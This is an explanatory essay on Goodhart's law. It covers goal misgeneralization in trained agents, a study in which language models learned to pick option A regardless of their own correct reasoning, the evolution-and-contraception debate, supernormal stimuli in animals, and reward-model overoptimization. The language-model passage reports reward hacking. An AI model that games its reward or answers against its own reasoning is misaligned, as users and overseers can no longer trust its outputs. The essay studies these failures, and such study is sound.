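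An agent can also cause the change in its environment. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields earned nothing, but when a monster ran into a shielded agent, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced levels without monsters and did not make this mistake. The shift was endogenous because the agent had removed the monsters itself. But the failure was not extremal, since even one more shield was useless once the monsters were gone.

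Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce the failure. The experiments show that it can happen with a correct reward, but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### How many revealing examples does training need?

If a proxy fails because training never separates it from the goal, an obvious remedy is to include situations that do. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. More variety was necessary in a maze where the reward was cheese. They let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near the top right corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

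Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made this idea precise. Their definition sorts the levels of a game into two kinds:

- In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. CoinRun with the coin at the far right is close to this.
- In a *distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than some amount C short of the best possible result for the true goal.

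In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share p of the levels are distinguishing in training and a larger share q are distinguishing in deployment. The shift is dangerous when p is close to 0 and q is close to 1.

Ordinary training can miss the problem. In an invented example, a mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99 points. The best possible average is 1, so training that ends once the average is within 0.01 of the best could produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels after deployment, the same mouse averages 0.1 points.

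Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average score, and p is no larger than ε, then some acceptable policy pursues the proxy and does badly in deployment. The average score therefore gives no reason to reject this policy, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

Their alternative is to train for minimax expected regret. Regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any level where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese. A perfect policy has no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε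 on every level. Its score in deployment is therefore within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes.

The adversary in this scheme helps the designer. It searches for weaknesses so that training can remove them.

The researchers tested both approaches in three maze games, with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to succeed in two of the games and 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most advanced version, in which the adversary could edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each, was robust at every nonzero share tested.

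Outside a small maze, a developer rarely knows the best possible score and usually has to estimate it. In a game with keys and chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on such estimates. The agent rarely did well on the revealing levels, so the estimated best score was too low and the adversary did not select them. The theorem also assumes that designers can produce the revealing situations before deployment and reward the right behaviour in them. If no such level appears and the adversary cannot create one, the agent never trains on one.

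### A language model that learned to answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same failure in language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to choose the right option. In one version of the training data, the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answer options shuffled.

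Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right after training on shuffled answers, but 31% after training where the answer was always A. The share of questions it answered with A rose from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training, so a correct but ambiguous reward does not determine which rule a model will learn.

The models' written reasoning showed that some could still solve the problems. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number and then picked A anyway. A search for the correct number in its reasoning found this pattern on about 19% of the problems. When a second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution, the figure was 66%. On both measures, the rate was close to zero or far lower when the same model had been trained on shuffled answers.

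The bias toward A also spread to other subjects, including biology, logic and management. On 50 questions about these subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. In a question with one harmful and one honest option, it chose the harmful one in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. That test used a single question, but swapping the options shows that the model responded to position, not harm.

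The researchers then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-3B almost entirely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. A developer who checked only the mathematics could miss how often the model still chose A.

### Did evolution train people to want descendants?

Many AI safety researchers see human evolution as a natural experiment in goal misgeneralization, with contraception as the main evidence. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a debate on the subject, opens with a passage by Nate Soares about apes whose hunger and sexual pleasure served their genetic fitness. When their descendants became intelligent enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness. Yudkowsky's earlier essay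 *Thou Art Godshatter* similarly argues that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it can lead to reproduction.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares supports this with thought experiments. Someone who wanted only to maximise fitness would let a surgeon replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that promoted their fitness more efficiently. They would also agree to be killed and have their atoms used to build a machine that spread their genes as effectively as possible. People love their children, but Soares doubts that they care whether those children have genomes. Most parents would still love a child whose mind had been moved to silicon.

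These cases are good evidence about what people value but weaker evidence about what they pursue in practice, because nobody has had to make such a choice. Contraception is better evidence of what people pursue, because millions of couples use it in order to prevent pregnancy.

Soares also separates the claim that people do not maximise fitness from the claim that an AI with a similarly loose relation to human values would be disastrous. He believes both but regards only the first as uncontroversial. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* disputed the first claim, arguing that some people do pursue fitness, if imperfectly. Its author later withdrew the essay, unsure what "maximizer" meant and whether someone who relies on proxies can count as one.

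#### The objection from lifetime learning

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with AI. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable.) In Pope's view, a person's training happens during their own life. When someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward system responds, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. This is what reward normally does, so nothing has misgeneralized, even though ice cream did not exist when the reward system evolved.

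The CoinRun experiment tested the same agent in two environments. Each modern person, however, is a new learner who inherits much the same reward system as ancestral humans but has different experiences, such as eating ice cream. The equivalent experiment would use the old reward function to train an untrained network in new levels. If the result was unwelcome, a designer would blame the reward function.

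Pope accepts that such a reward function can fail. If it rewards only things that correlated with success in one environment, those things may no longer lead to success for new learners in another. He objects to treating this as evidence that an AI will behave well in training and then change once it is deployed. He adds that developers can watch a system and correct it during training, whereas evolution could not intervene in anyone's upbringing.

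Defenders of the comparison reply that selection over generations is a form of training too. It changes what newborns inherit, and those inherited tendencies then meet conditions in which selection never tested them. A language model likewise goes through a long period of training and then adapts to the text in each conversation. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that being able to explain one event in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about anything else. That is a fair reply to a complete ban on the analogy, but it does not show that contraception involves the same mechanism as CoinRun.

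#### The objection that fitness was never a target

Another objection is that evolution had no goal for people to depart from. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. The basic theory of evolution can even be stated without the word "fitness". On this view, "evolution optimised humans for fitness" means little more than that selection favoured whatever traits it favoured, and these changed with circumstances. For example, a bacterium that makes a toxin may do well among rivals it can kill, but badly once they are resistant and the toxin only wastes energy. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was always for getting the coin.

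This weakens any argument that relies on fitness being a single, constant objective, but it does not affect the narrower claim about mismatch. That claim requires only a trait that spread because of some effect and kept operating after the effect stopped. Sexual desire led to children in almost any ancestral environment, however much other selection pressures varied.

#### The objection from human numbers

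Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that fitness can serve as the objective and argues that humans have done extremely well by it. Cannell calls the growth of the human population a "runaway alignment success" when measured by how many copies of human genes exist. Cannell also cites the command to be fruitful and multiply and the old nobility's concern with bloodlines as signs that some people have consciously wanted something close to fitness.

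Human population growth is evidence against the idea that intelligence immediately made humans fail by evolution's standard. But it doesn't show what people were aiming at, because a population can grow when food and medicine improve even if nobody cares about genes. By total body mass, cattle have done better than humans because people breed them for food. Past growth also doesn't settle what happens under contraception, which became reliable and widespread only after much of that growth had begun.

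Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that fitness in Darwin's sense is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have, and that reproductive success alone does not show that a trait is an adaptation. The trait must have spread because its design gave it an advantage over the alternatives. A large population therefore does not prove that human desires are well designed for reproduction in modern conditions, nor does one childless couple prove that they are badly designed.

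### Contraception under each reading

Pope and Soares largely agree that people inherited a desire for sex that doesn't depend on the chance of conception, and that contraception broke the usual link between sex and conception. They disagree about which process counts as the training.

| | Natural selection as the training | A person's lifetime as the training |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | A population, through changes in its genes | One person's brain |
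| What guides the learning | Differences in reproduction | Pleasure, affection and other inherited rewards |
| What is new | Contraception, which ancestral selection never included | Nothing, for someone who grew up with contraception |
| Result of contraceptive sex | Poor: fewer descendants | Good: the reward still arrives |
| Name of the failure | Goal misgeneralization | Misspecified reward, if the goal is fitness |

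If natural selection is the training, contraception fits Shah and colleagues' definition well. Most couples who use it are able to have more children but skilfully pursue other ends, such as pleasure, closeness, a career, or more time and money for the children they already have. Unlike the island birds, they would not behave differently if they had better information. The lesson for AI would be that a system can come to understand exactly what its training favoured and still pursue something else.

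If a person's lifetime counts as the training, contraception is an ordinary case of learning from reward, because couples who use it still get the reward they learned to seek. An example of misgeneralization would be a child who learns from ice lollies that cold things are nice to lick, and then licks a frozen metal pole and gets no such reward. The lesson for AI would be to check whether an old reward still suits new conditions before using it to train new systems in them.

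The lifetime reading better describes how a person comes to use contraception, since people learn about it and choose it within their own lives. Only the evolutionary reading addresses why sexual desire has no built-in check for conception. Under either reading, contraception is not a close match for CoinRun, where the agent had finished learning before it was placed in a changed environment. People keep learning throughout their lives, and natural selection continues.

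Under both readings, sexual desire has become a worse proxy for reproduction because conditions changed. Whether this is a mismatch in Lloyd and colleagues' sense depends on whether it causes harm. There may be no harm to wellbeing, but harm to fitness is plausible in countries where the average couple has too few children to replace themselves. Showing this would require comparing people with different inherited tendencies, such as a stronger or weaker direct wish for children, to see which leave more descendants under modern conditions. A couple who delay one birth to look after an older child may lose no fitness. If the differences are heritable, selection will favour people who have children despite having access to contraception, though this could take many generations.

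Contraception also differs from the case of the island birds in where the change came from. Rats and cats arrived from outside, whereas people invented contraception because they wanted sex without pregnancy. Humanity as a whole changed its own environment, as the agent in Shah and colleagues' game did when it made the monsters disappear.

The other tests still point to a changed environment. The link to reproduction fails whether a couple have sex once a month or every day, so the cause is not an extreme amount of sex. Drug companies profit from the pill, but they sell couples what the couples want. Couples who avoid pregnancy by tracking fertile days weaken the same link without buying anything.

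## Why do animals prefer exaggerated stimuli to natural ones?

A supernormal stimulus makes the response itself stronger, unlike contraception, which broke the link between sexual desire and reproduction without strengthening the desire. The best-known case comes from herring gulls, whose chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill until the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck reported that newly hatched chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it looked nothing like a gull.

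A chick can make this mistake because inborn responses depend on only a few features of an object, which Tinbergen (1948) called sign stimuli in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. A male robin defending a territory will attack a bare tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is brown. The features also add together. A male grayling butterfly chases a paper model more often if it is darker, closer or fluttering, and an improvement in one feature can make up for a weakness in another. An experimenter can therefore leave out most of the animal and exaggerate the few features that affect the response.

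### What the gull experiments found

The early evidence was less clear than textbooks suggest. In the 1930s the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed two chicks a stuffed head with a red patch and another whose patch he had painted yellow. They pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the one with the yellow patch. Tinbergen then tried cardboard heads with patches of several colours, an experiment later writers often cited as proof that chicks prefer red.

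In Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, according to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009). Tinbergen later decided that this was because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in old data sheets at Leiden University, and that students on his course suggested repeating the experiment.

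The team ran the experiment twice with copies of the original models. The red patch was the chicks' favourite when every model was shown equally often, but not when red was shown more often, as Tinbergen had done. He had guessed correctly that the extra showings made the chicks lose interest in red, although he never carried out the experiment he later described. This corrects the finding about patch colour but doesn't affect the result with the rod.

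Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) tested it in a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and tested them when they were about a day old. In 30 seconds they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, a card model of a head in profile 17.1 times, and a model of the head's underside 16.2 times.

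She included the underside to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggested explanation, that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from below, where the patch looks long and thin like the rod. But the underside did no better than the profile, and chicks of gull species without a red patch also respond strongly to rods.

In another experiment, Ross-Smith gave 22 chicks an ordinary head, four heads that each had one feature of the rod, and the rod itself.

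| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Thin bill | 10.5 |
| Long bill | 11.1 |
| Red bill with a yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 |

The four features on their own added about 11 pecks in total, close to the rod's lead of 10.5 pecks over the ordinary head. Most of those 11 pecks came from the stripes.

The size of the effect depends on what else a chick has seen. When most of the models had three of the rod's four features, the ordinary head received 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general rate of pecking.

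The stripes are also a puzzle, because no gull has white stripes on its bill. Ross-Smith's preferred explanation is that the rod looks like food. Young chicks on the island where she worked often ate ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. An earlier study had found that chicks call when they see realistic heads but peck at rods almost silently, as if the rods were food. She could not rule out the other main explanation, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. If the food explanation is right, the rod is better described as a mixture of bill and worm than as an exaggerated bill.

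### Eggs, wingbeats and crests

The evidence from eggs fits the idea of exaggeration better. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, made about 200 fake eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. Some were giant, some square and some painted with unusual patterns. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he replaced real eggs with these and watched the gulls' reactions. The gulls ignored flat eggs beside the nest and had little interest in square ones, but went to great lengths to retrieve a large egg with rounded corners.

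Male silver-washed fritillaries, a kind of orange butterfly, recognise females partly by the flicker of their wings. In work published in 1958, Dietrich Magnus imitated this flicker with a rotating striped drum. A flying female produces only about ten flashes a second, but the males preferred faster and faster flicker up to about 140, near the limit of what their eyes can separate.

An animal may even prefer a feature that its own species lacks. Ross-Smith cites work in which female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, preferred males with crests like those of two related species. The natural stimulus is also not always the most effective one. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks pecked less at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season than at a red beak with the black tip that adults have in winter.

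### Why selection leaves such preferences in place

In a hypothetical colony, every gull egg has a volume between 70 and 100 cubic centimetres, and larger eggs are more likely to hatch. One gull prefers larger eggs up to 100 cubic centimetres and then loses interest, while another prefers larger eggs without limit. Both make the same choices and raise the same number of chicks because no egg in the colony exceeds 100 cubic centimetres. Selection therefore cannot favour the first gull until somebody puts a giant egg beside the nest. This is like training a maze agent only on levels where the cheese is in the corner.

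This explains why an unlimited preference can survive, but not why animals have one in the first place. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that selection often acts more strongly against errors in one direction than in the other. A gull that is too ready to accept small objects may waste weeks incubating a pebble or an egg that will never hatch, but being too ready to accept oversized ones does no harm because none exist. Selection therefore shifts the preference towards larger eggs, with no opposing pressure to limit it.

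The way senses work gives a second reason. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how animals respond to unfamiliar stimuli, with evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found two main patterns:

- Some changes rearrange the stimulation without increasing it, as when a light changes colour but stays equally bright. The response then peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there.
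- Other changes increase the stimulation, as when a sound becomes louder. The response then often keeps rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a much stronger response than familiar ones.

An animal can therefore prefer ever-higher values of one feature but an intermediate value of another. Ross-Smith tested 54 chicks with rods of seven widths and found that they preferred intermediate ones. The chicks pecked 18.6 times at rods 3 and 4.5 millimetres wide, compared with 13.3 times at a 1-millimetre rod and 15.7 times at a 12-millimetre rod.

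Natural selection may also have limited the bill rather than the chick's response. Razorbills, seabirds related to gulls, have a white stripe on the bill, so gulls could perhaps have evolved one too. Ross-Smith suggests that a striped bill might do more harm than good, because chicks would waste energy pecking at it and might not turn to the food when it arrived. The red patch also signals the adult's health through its colour and size. In *Families on the spot (2009)*, yellow-legged gulls doubled their feeding effort after researchers enlarged their partner's patch.

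### Peak shift, the learned version

Animals can also learn such a preference. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a key lit by greenish light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Some of the pigeons also learned that pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 555 or 560, brought no food. When Hanson then showed them a range of colours, the pigeons trained only on the rewarded light pecked most at about 550. Those that had learned to avoid the longer wavelength pecked most at about 540, a colour that had never brought them food. Psychologists call this peak shift, because the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

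The traditional explanation, from the psychologist Kenneth Spence, is that the animal learns two things. Reward makes it more likely to respond to 550 and similar colours, while lack of reward makes it less likely to respond to 560 and similar colours. The response to any colour is the first effect minus the second, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Wavelength | Effect of reward | Effect of no reward | Response |
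|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 540 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 550 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 560 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The pigeon responds most to 540 because that colour is still similar to the rewarded one but further from the unrewarded one.

Subtraction explains where the peak moves but not how high it is. In the table, it lowers the strongest response from 10 to 6, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more at 540 than the other pigeons did at 550. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* instead compares stimuli by the overlap between the patterns of activity they cause in the sense organs, an approach meant to avoid several problems with the older theory.

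Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. In both cases, an animal has to distinguish things worth responding to from things that are not, and it responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs more from the second group than anything it has encountered. In peak shift, the animal learns this distinction from experience, while an inborn preference evolves through selection over generations. For example, selection would favor a preference for larger eggs if small, infertile eggs were common and giant ones never occurred.

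### How well does extremal Goodhart fit?

Among the animal experiments, the giant egg is the closest to extremal Goodhart, with reproductive fitness as the goal. Size is a proxy for whether an egg will hatch, but a wooden egg won't hatch however large it is. A gull that sat on the wooden egg instead of its own eggs would lose them.

However, a gull normally chooses among a few objects near its nest, which is very weak selection. Baerends made 200 eggs and tested which ones the gulls wanted, and Tinbergen similarly tried one model after another until he found the rod. The experimenters therefore applied most of the optimisation pressure, using preferences the birds already had. This resembles adversarial Goodhart, but the experimenters didn't need the birds to lose anything, whereas a cuckoo or an orchid benefits from deceiving another species.

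Barrett (2010, *Supernormal Stimuli*) points out that animals mostly meet these stimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas people make their own. If so, extremal Goodhart may fit humans better than the animals for which the term "supernormal stimuli" was coined, because people both have the preference and search for ways to satisfy it. But Barrett's examples range from candy and stuffed animals to atomic bombs, and many lack the evidence that exists for gull chicks, which is a stronger measured response to the artificial object than to a natural one.

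Some supernormal stimuli also do little harm to the animals that respond to them, so they don't show that the proxy has failed badly. The chicks in Ross-Smith's first test gave the rod about five more pecks than the head, but they still had several days' supply of yolk, so a few wasted pecks would hardly have mattered. Female long-tailed widowbirds prefer males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, but a female that chooses one still mates with a real male of her own species. She may choose a slightly worse father than she would have otherwise, or she may lose nothing.

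### Solar panels and aquatic insects

Solar panels unintentionally attract insects, causing losses outside the laboratory. Mayflies and many other insects that lay their eggs in water find it by looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. For most of their evolutionary history, a surface that reflected such light was nearly always water.

In 2010 the biophysicist Gábor Horváth and colleagues measured how much several solar panels polarised the light they reflected, and tested how strongly the panels attracted insects in the field. Water typically polarises between 30% and 70% of the light it reflects, while the panels polarised almost 100% at certain angles. Mayflies, horseflies and other insects made egg-laying movements above the panels more often than above less polarising surfaces, including water, even though eggs laid on a panel die.

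The three earlier tests give mixed results here. Polarised light still leads insects to suitable places among ponds and streams, so the proxy works on ordinary options. But people have changed the surroundings by adding surfaces that look like water. This shift is exogenous because the insects did not cause it.

The panels also polarise light more strongly than water does, which helps them draw insects away from real ponds. But eggs laid on a panel die because the surface is dry, so a panel that polarised only half its light would be just as deadly to them. Very sweet food is different because the sugar itself does the harm.

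Finally, no one gains from the insects' mistake. Horváth and colleagues found that adding white borders, which do not polarise light, made the same surfaces 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects. A panel manufacturer has no reason to try to reverse that effect. This case is best described as a changed environment made worse by an extreme cue.

The panels may also change the selection that produced the preference. If some insects avoid light that is more strongly polarised than any pond reflects, and that tendency is inherited, they should now leave more offspring than insects that prefer such light.

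### Images made for single neurons

Tinbergen had to build his models by hand. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues automated a similar search for single neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They used an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search worked as follows:

1. Show the monkey a set of generated pictures and record how strongly a chosen neuron fires at each.
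2. Keep the lists of numbers behind the most effective pictures.
3. Combine these lists and make small random changes to produce new pictures.
4. Repeat for many rounds.

The resulting pictures often activated the neurons more strongly than the natural images the researchers had tried. Some contained shapes like parts of faces or animals, while others had no obvious subject.

In the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo built a computer model that predicted how neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, would respond to an image. They then changed images until the model predicted the highest possible response, and showed the resulting images to monkeys. On average, these images produced about 40% more activity than natural ones.

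Their method was a hard test of a proxy, since the computer searched for images with high predicted activity rather than high activity in the brain. The search could have found images that worked only in the model, but the predictions were accurate enough that the images drove many neurons beyond their natural range. Reward models often do worse under this kind of search.

Like the ethologists' work, these experiments show that the strongest response need not be to a natural object. But they have no obvious counterpart to a gull losing its eggs, since the monkeys did not choose the images or act on them, and a neuron that fires strongly has not necessarily failed at anything.

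In 2022 Binxu Wang and Ponce started with the images that excited a neuron most and gradually changed them. The neuron's activity fell in a smooth bell-shaped curve. The neurons therefore had preferred images, just as the chicks had a preferred width of rod, and did not simply respond more to more extreme ones.

In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues tried a similar approach on people. They used a language model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to different sentences, then chose new sentences that they expected to produce very high or very low activity. Brain scans of new volunteers confirmed the predictions. Surprising sentences tended to produce more activity than predictable ones, but this doesn't mean that people prefer to read them.

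## What happens when a machine-learning reward is pushed to extremes?

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's computer model of monkey neurons still made useful predictions for images chosen to score highly on it. Reward models often fail this kind of test. When developers optimise a chatbot hard enough against a reward model, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

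To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a network, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to give the preferred answer the higher score. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A leads by 1 point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, rising to 95% for a lead of 3 points.

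Developers commonly use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

Either way, the search moves towards answers that the original chatbot rarely wrote, whereas the comparisons mostly came from answers it wrote often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, because its data doesn't show where this stops being true. This is much like a gull's unlimited preference for larger eggs, except that the search finds the extreme answers itself, without an experimenter having to supply them.

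### The gold-model experiment

Finding where quality starts to fall would take very many human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised GPT-3 series language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

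They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For a new model P and a starting model Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over the answers that P produces, using natural logarithms. If P never gives the answers that made up half of Q's total probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

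With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early improvement and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. As an invented example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 give these values for best-of-n sampling:

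| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where it is α²/4β = 1. In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a smaller gain than choosing from ten. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

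Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement.

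These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold score is therefore an imperfect measure of answer quality too. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their experiment does not measure any further gap between the gold score and what people want.

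### More data raises the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave each proxy its best gold score.

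The best gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Whatever method someone uses to learn from the comparisons, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

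K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation can help while K is below roughly log(pM). Above that, the data contain too little information for further optimisation to achieve anything, so a developer with more comparisons can optimise further before reaching this limit.

The square-root formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak scores when the labels had no errors, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The study also used a gold model instead of people, and an idealised form of reinforcement learning instead of actual training.

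Aouad and colleagues also cite 2024 work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' basic pattern has therefore held up in newer models and with other methods, though their explanation for the fall is less settled.

### Why the true score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the goal to extremal Goodhart, in which the search leaves the range where the reward model learned to score answers. They reason that ordinary measurement error isn't enough to explain the fall, because independent bell-curve errors only slow the rise in the expected goal. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which would have been an adversarial failure.

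Heavy-tailed error is another possible cause. Suppose answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and a reward model measures quality exactly except for a random glitch that gives one answer in 10,000 a score of 100, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will nearly always be excellent, because the batch has only about a 1% chance of containing a glitch. With 100,000 answers, the highest score will almost certainly come from a glitch, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.5, the same as for an answer picked at random.

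*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the goal has an upper limit and large errors become exponentially rarer, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off as selection on the proxy gets stronger. When errors follow a power law, so that very large ones are much more common, the expected value rises, then falls sharply and returns to the average for no selection.

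They warn that even a good correlation between proxy and goal may justify only mild selection. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to particular heavy-tailed errors, not to proxies in general. In one of their examples, where the goal was also heavy-tailed, the harm appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million.

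#### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot-written texts, and also searched for text with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, meaning extreme scores became rare at least exponentially fast, and one set was ambiguous. The search found higher scores, but only for text that a chatbot would almost never write.

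This is evidence against heavy tails as the usual cause of overoptimization, but it comes from only two models and an incomplete search. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in Gao's experiment the error depended on the quality of the answer. If a reward model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but mediocre ones erratically, the highest scores may go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate, even if huge errors are rare.

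When a proxy's error depends on the goal, selection can also make the result worse than choosing at random, which the glitch in the earlier example could not do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where errors average zero at every level of the goal but have heavier tails when the outcome is worse. Stronger selection then lowers the expected goal without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes another case, where large errors go with low values of the goal and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail weight alone does not show how dangerous a proxy is.

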